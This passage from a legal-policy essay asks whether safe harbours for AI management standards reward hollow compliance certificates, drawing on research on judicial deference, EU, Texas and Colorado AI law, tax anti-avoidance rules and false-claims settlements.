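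Some invented figures show how this changes the firm's incentives. The firm expects one claim of £400,000 over three years. Without a certificate, it has a 60% chance of losing that claim, so its expected cost is £240,000. A hollow certificate costs £30,000 and makes no patient safer. A genuine safety programme costs £100,000, including the certificate, and halves the expected number of claims.

| Rule | Chance of losing a claim with a hollow certificate | Chance with a genuine programme | Total cost, hollow | Total cost, genuine |
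|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 60% | 40% | £270,000 | £180,000 |
| Evidence of care | 55% | 25% | £250,000 | £150,000 |
| Presumption | 20% | 10% | £110,000 | £120,000 |
| Full safe harbour | 0% | 0% | £30,000 | £100,000 |

Under the first two rules, a firm's cheapest option is a genuine programme, and a certificate without one is worse than no certificate. A presumption or safe harbour makes the certificate without a genuine programme the cheapest option.

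The result for the presumption is close. If the patient's chance of winning against the hollow firm rose from 20% to above 22.5%, the genuine programme would be cheaper again. A court order to hand over the risk register and test results might easily raise her chance that much. The order would make no difference under a full safe harbour, because her claim would fail whatever she found.

The evidence rule works here because the court examines what lies behind the certificate. American judges have often not done so with employers' policies.

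### How judges came to trust employers' policies

The sociologist Lauren Edelman, who had studied symbolic compliance among American employers, later worked with Krieger and colleagues on *When organizations rule* (2011), an analysis of a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of measures such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies.

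Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same opinions and describe the coding. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how each judge treated 45 kinds of policy, procedure and office. They coded "deference" when a judge used one of these as a sign of fair treatment in any of three ways:

- The judge never asked whether it worked. In a 1984 case, an appeal court held it against a dismissed hospital worker that he had not used the grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless".
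- The judge called it adequate despite strong evidence to the contrary. In a 1988 case, the employer had chosen whom to lay off with a formal rating system, then gone back and changed the system. The court dismissed this as irrelevant.
- The judge admitted that it was flawed and relied on it anyway. In a case from 2000, a harassment policy required an employee to complain first to her supervisor, the man she accused. The court ruled for the employer and wrote that "any reasonable policy will do".

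In the district courts, where federal cases begin, judges deferred to employers' policies in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. These figures probably understate the problem, because a judge who examined a policy even briefly did not count as deferring. Part of the rise, though, may have come from more employers having policies to show.

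Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when employees lacked clout and when the ruling depended on something judges could not observe, chiefly an employer's intention to discriminate. Courts have similar difficulty seeing whether an AI developer took reasonable care internally.

After statistical adjustment, the employee's odds of winning anything were about a third as high for each additional measure that a judge deferred to. An employee with an even chance of winning would drop to about 25% with one such measure, or to about 23% if the judge had instead examined the measure and found it adequate.

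This doesn't prove that deference caused the defeats, because a judge may first decide for the employer and then mention the policy to justify the ruling. Krieger and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this explains the whole link. The link was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held in cases about intent where the employer asked to win without a trial, even though judges aren't allowed to draw inferences in the employer's favour at that stage.

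Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that organisations help shape the law that regulates them. The policies employers adopt in response to a vague law become so common that judges regard them as what a fair employer does. Employers' lawyers then cite the rulings and advise clients to adopt the same policies, whether or not they work. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made anti-harassment policies and complaint procedures part of a formal defence to some harassment claims.

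Legislators can complete this loop for AI before any court has heard a case. Colorado wrote ISO/IEC 42001 into a statutory defence in May 2024, five months after ISO published the standard.

### The presumption in the EU

The EU's presumption of conformity covers only the legal requirements that the underlying standard addresses. Once the high-risk rules apply, EN 18286 could help the X-ray firm show that it runs a proper quality management system, but not that its software is accurate.

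National authorities will be able to overcome the presumption. Under Article 79, an authority that has reason to think a system is risky can evaluate it and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. If the system fails because the standard is inadequate, the authority must say so when it notifies the Commission and other countries. Article 82 requires providers to deal with risks to health, safety or fundamental rights even when their systems comply with the Act.

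Challenging the standard itself is harder. Under the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation, a member state or the European Parliament can object that a standard does not fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission may then restrict or withdraw the standard's citation. A patient or a rejected loan applicant has no right to start this procedure and would have to persuade a member state or the Parliament to object.

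The presumption also does not settle claims for damages. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the maker refuses to disclose evidence that a court has ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective. This would help the X-ray patient, who can't see the records, but not someone who lost only a loan, because the directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data.

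### The NIST defence in Texas

Texas's AI law is often described as rewarding firms that follow the NIST framework. The governor signed it on 22 June 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026 (IAPP, *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*). DLA Piper (2025) lists substantial compliance with NIST's generative AI profile as a safe harbour in its own right.

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* is narrower. A defendant escapes liability if it "discovers a violation" through feedback, testing, following state agencies' guidelines or an internal review. It can rely on an internal review only if it also follows the NIST profile or another recognised framework. A firm that follows the profile perfectly but discovers no violation has no defence under this clause.

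The clause does not require the firm to fix what it finds. Read literally, it would protect a firm that discovered a violation in testing and did not fix it. A court might well reject that reading, since the act requires courts to interpret it broadly in line with its purposes, which include protecting people from foreseeable risks.

The act gives firms other protections that matter more. It presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, even one that followed no framework. The attorney general must also give a firm 60 days' notice and can't sue if the firm cures the violation in that time. Most of the bans on private firms concern intentional misconduct, such as building a system to discriminate unlawfully. An honest mistake in X-ray software would not violate those bans. The patient could not sue under the act, and its defences would not apply to her negligence claim because they cover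 only actions by the attorney general.

### What became of Colorado's defence

Colorado's first AI law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect against discrimination. A firm that completed listed steps, such as an impact assessment for deployers, would be presumed to have taken this care, according to the official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024).

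The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) offered a separate defence to a firm that discovered a violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, cured it, and complied with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent framework. The firm bore the burden of proof, and the defence applied only against the attorney general. Under these conditions, a hollow certificate would have been of little use on its own.

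No firm used the defence, because the law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and x.AI, the developer of the Grok models, challenged it in court. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The attorney general also confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*).

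On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says the new law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless x.AI's challenge delays it. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* says it drops the duty of care, the yearly impact assessments and the defences. Losing the defences matters less to firms because the main duty those defences protected them against is gone too.

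Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires notices to consumers and a chance for human review after a decision that goes against them. It also states that compliance is no defence under any other law. If a rejected job applicant sues for discrimination, the employer can't win by showing that it sent every notice on time.

Connecticut chose something close to the evidence rule. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that courts there may treat anti-bias testing as a mitigating factor in employment discrimination cases. An employer can't defend itself just by saying that an automated system was involved. Whether this rewards real testing depends on whether judges read the tests or, like many of the judges in Edelman's sample, only note that the employer has some.

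### General anti-avoidance rules

Rules against complying with only the letter of the law have existed longest in tax law. A general anti-avoidance rule lets a tax authority cancel a benefit that a taxpayer obtained within the wording of the law but against its purpose. It is a version of the general principles that McBarnet and Picciotto favour.

Canada has had a general anti-avoidance rule for tax since 1988. In one case under it, a company called Deans Knight had about C$90 million of unused tax deductions. Canadian law restricts the use of such deductions once someone new acquires control of the company. A 2008 agreement gave an investor much of the practical power of a controlling owner, but not the voting majority that legally counted as control. The company then started a new business and used the deductions against its profits. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled seven to one that the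 arrangement abused the restriction.

The government has also lost important cases. In 2005 the same court ruled for a bank that had bought trailers and leased them back to the seller to obtain tax deductions. It held that taxpayers should get the benefit of the doubt when abuse is unclear. In the 1970s Australian courts interpreted an earlier general rule so narrowly that parliament replaced it in 1981. Court cases can't show how many schemes such rules deterred, but these suggest the rules do little unless judges are willing to apply them.

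This approach creates uncertainty. Deans Knight won in the Tax Court in 2019, lost on appeal, and got a final ruling 15 years after the agreement. Britain limits this uncertainty by confining its 2013 rule to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. The tax authority must also consult an outside panel before using the rule. This caution lets milder avoidance escape.

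A similar rule for AI would catch the supplier that replaced credit scores with coloured bands. It could also worry a supplier that had simplified its product for good reasons and was no longer covered by the law as a result. A panel that answered questions before a product's release would help such a supplier, but firms with the best lawyers would probably also use it to learn how far they could go without breaking the rule.

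### Duties defined by result

Lawmakers can instead make a firm liable for the harm its system causes. A firm that must compensate every patient its software injures benefits from a risk file only if the work behind the file prevents injuries.

Under such a duty, a careful firm is unsure whether it has complied until it sees whether harm occurs. The duty also works poorly for very large harms. A company with £10 million in assets that causes £1 billion of damage can pay only 1% of it, so the threat of liability gives it much too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers may then ask for a certificate, which brings back the original problem.

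Some duties fall between requiring a procedure and requiring a result, because they describe how the procedure must actually be carried out. Colorado's new law defines "meaningful human review" as review by a trained person who can override the decision, looks at the underlying evidence and "does not default to the system output". An employee who clicks "confirm" on every case would not meet this definition. But a court has to decide how much agreement with the software counts as defaulting to it, and the law requires the review only where it is commercially reasonable.

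### False claims and whistleblowers

A firm that exaggerates its compliance can be liable for the exaggeration itself, as TRUSTe was over its missed privacy reviews. In January 2025 the FTC announced a settlement with accessiBe, which sold an AI tool for making websites usable by disabled people. The agency alleged that accessiBe had falsely claimed the tool could make any website comply with the main accessibility guidelines. The company agreed to pay $1 million without admitting or denying the allegations.

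A literally true statement can be deceptive under US consumer law if it gives reasonable customers a false impression. Advertising "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on a page selling a product outside the certificate's scope might therefore be deceptive. But firms can't be sure in advance how a regulator will read an advertisement, so cautious ones may say less or choose phrases that are hard to disprove, like "aligned with NIST". A duty to publish the certificate's scope would make this harder for certified firms.

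Penalties for false claims are most useful when someone inside the firm can report the false claims. MORSECORP, an American defence contractor, had to assess its own compliance with a NIST cybersecurity standard on a scale from −203 to 110. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that the true score was −142, but it did not correct the figure until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. In 2025 the company admitted these facts and agreed to pay $4.6 million. An insider had sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The insider received $851,000 of the settlement.

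That law applies only to claims for government money, so it would not cover a firm that sells hiring software to private employers. Most protections for AI whistleblowers address retaliation and offer no reward. Connecticut's new act, for example, protects employees of frontier developers, as Arnold & Porter note. Protecting whistleblowers reduces firms' legal certainty little, since it leaves their duties unchanged. But it makes legitimate secrets harder to keep, and a mistaken report can lead to an expensive investigation.

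### The case for a legal reward

Supporters of safe harbours argue that few firms would adopt a voluntary standard without some legal benefit. Ohio's 2018 data protection law follows this reasoning. It gives businesses a defence to certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. Legislators described the law as an incentive for voluntary improvement.

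The X-ray example supports part of the argument, because a modest legal reward can lead the firm to do safety work it would not otherwise do. If the genuine programme cost £170,000 instead of £100,000, the firm's total cost under the no-effect rule would be £250,000 with the programme and £240,000 without it, so the firm would do nothing. If the certificate and the work behind it counted as evidence, the total with the programme would fall to £220,000, and the firm would run the programme. A presumption would reward the firm more, reducing that total to £190,000, but the total with a hollow certificate would be only £110,000.

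Experience gives the argument weaker support. US states that protected firms' environmental self-audits did not see more facilities join ISO 14001, although that protection did not depend on holding a certificate. Demand for ISO/IEC 42001 also seems to be growing, probably because customers ask for it, even though the certificate has almost no legal effect. Customers are less likely to ask when the risk falls on other people, such as loan applicants, so a legal reward may matter more in those cases.

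Lawmakers who want to offer legal protection can attach conditions that a hollow programme would struggle to meet. They could require a firm to prove that it found and fixed the problem, as in Colorado's abandoned defence, and to give the injured person the relevant test results. They could also let the protection reduce penalties without blocking compensation. Each condition makes the protection less certain, and a small firm that can't predict whether it will qualify may decide not to adopt the standard.
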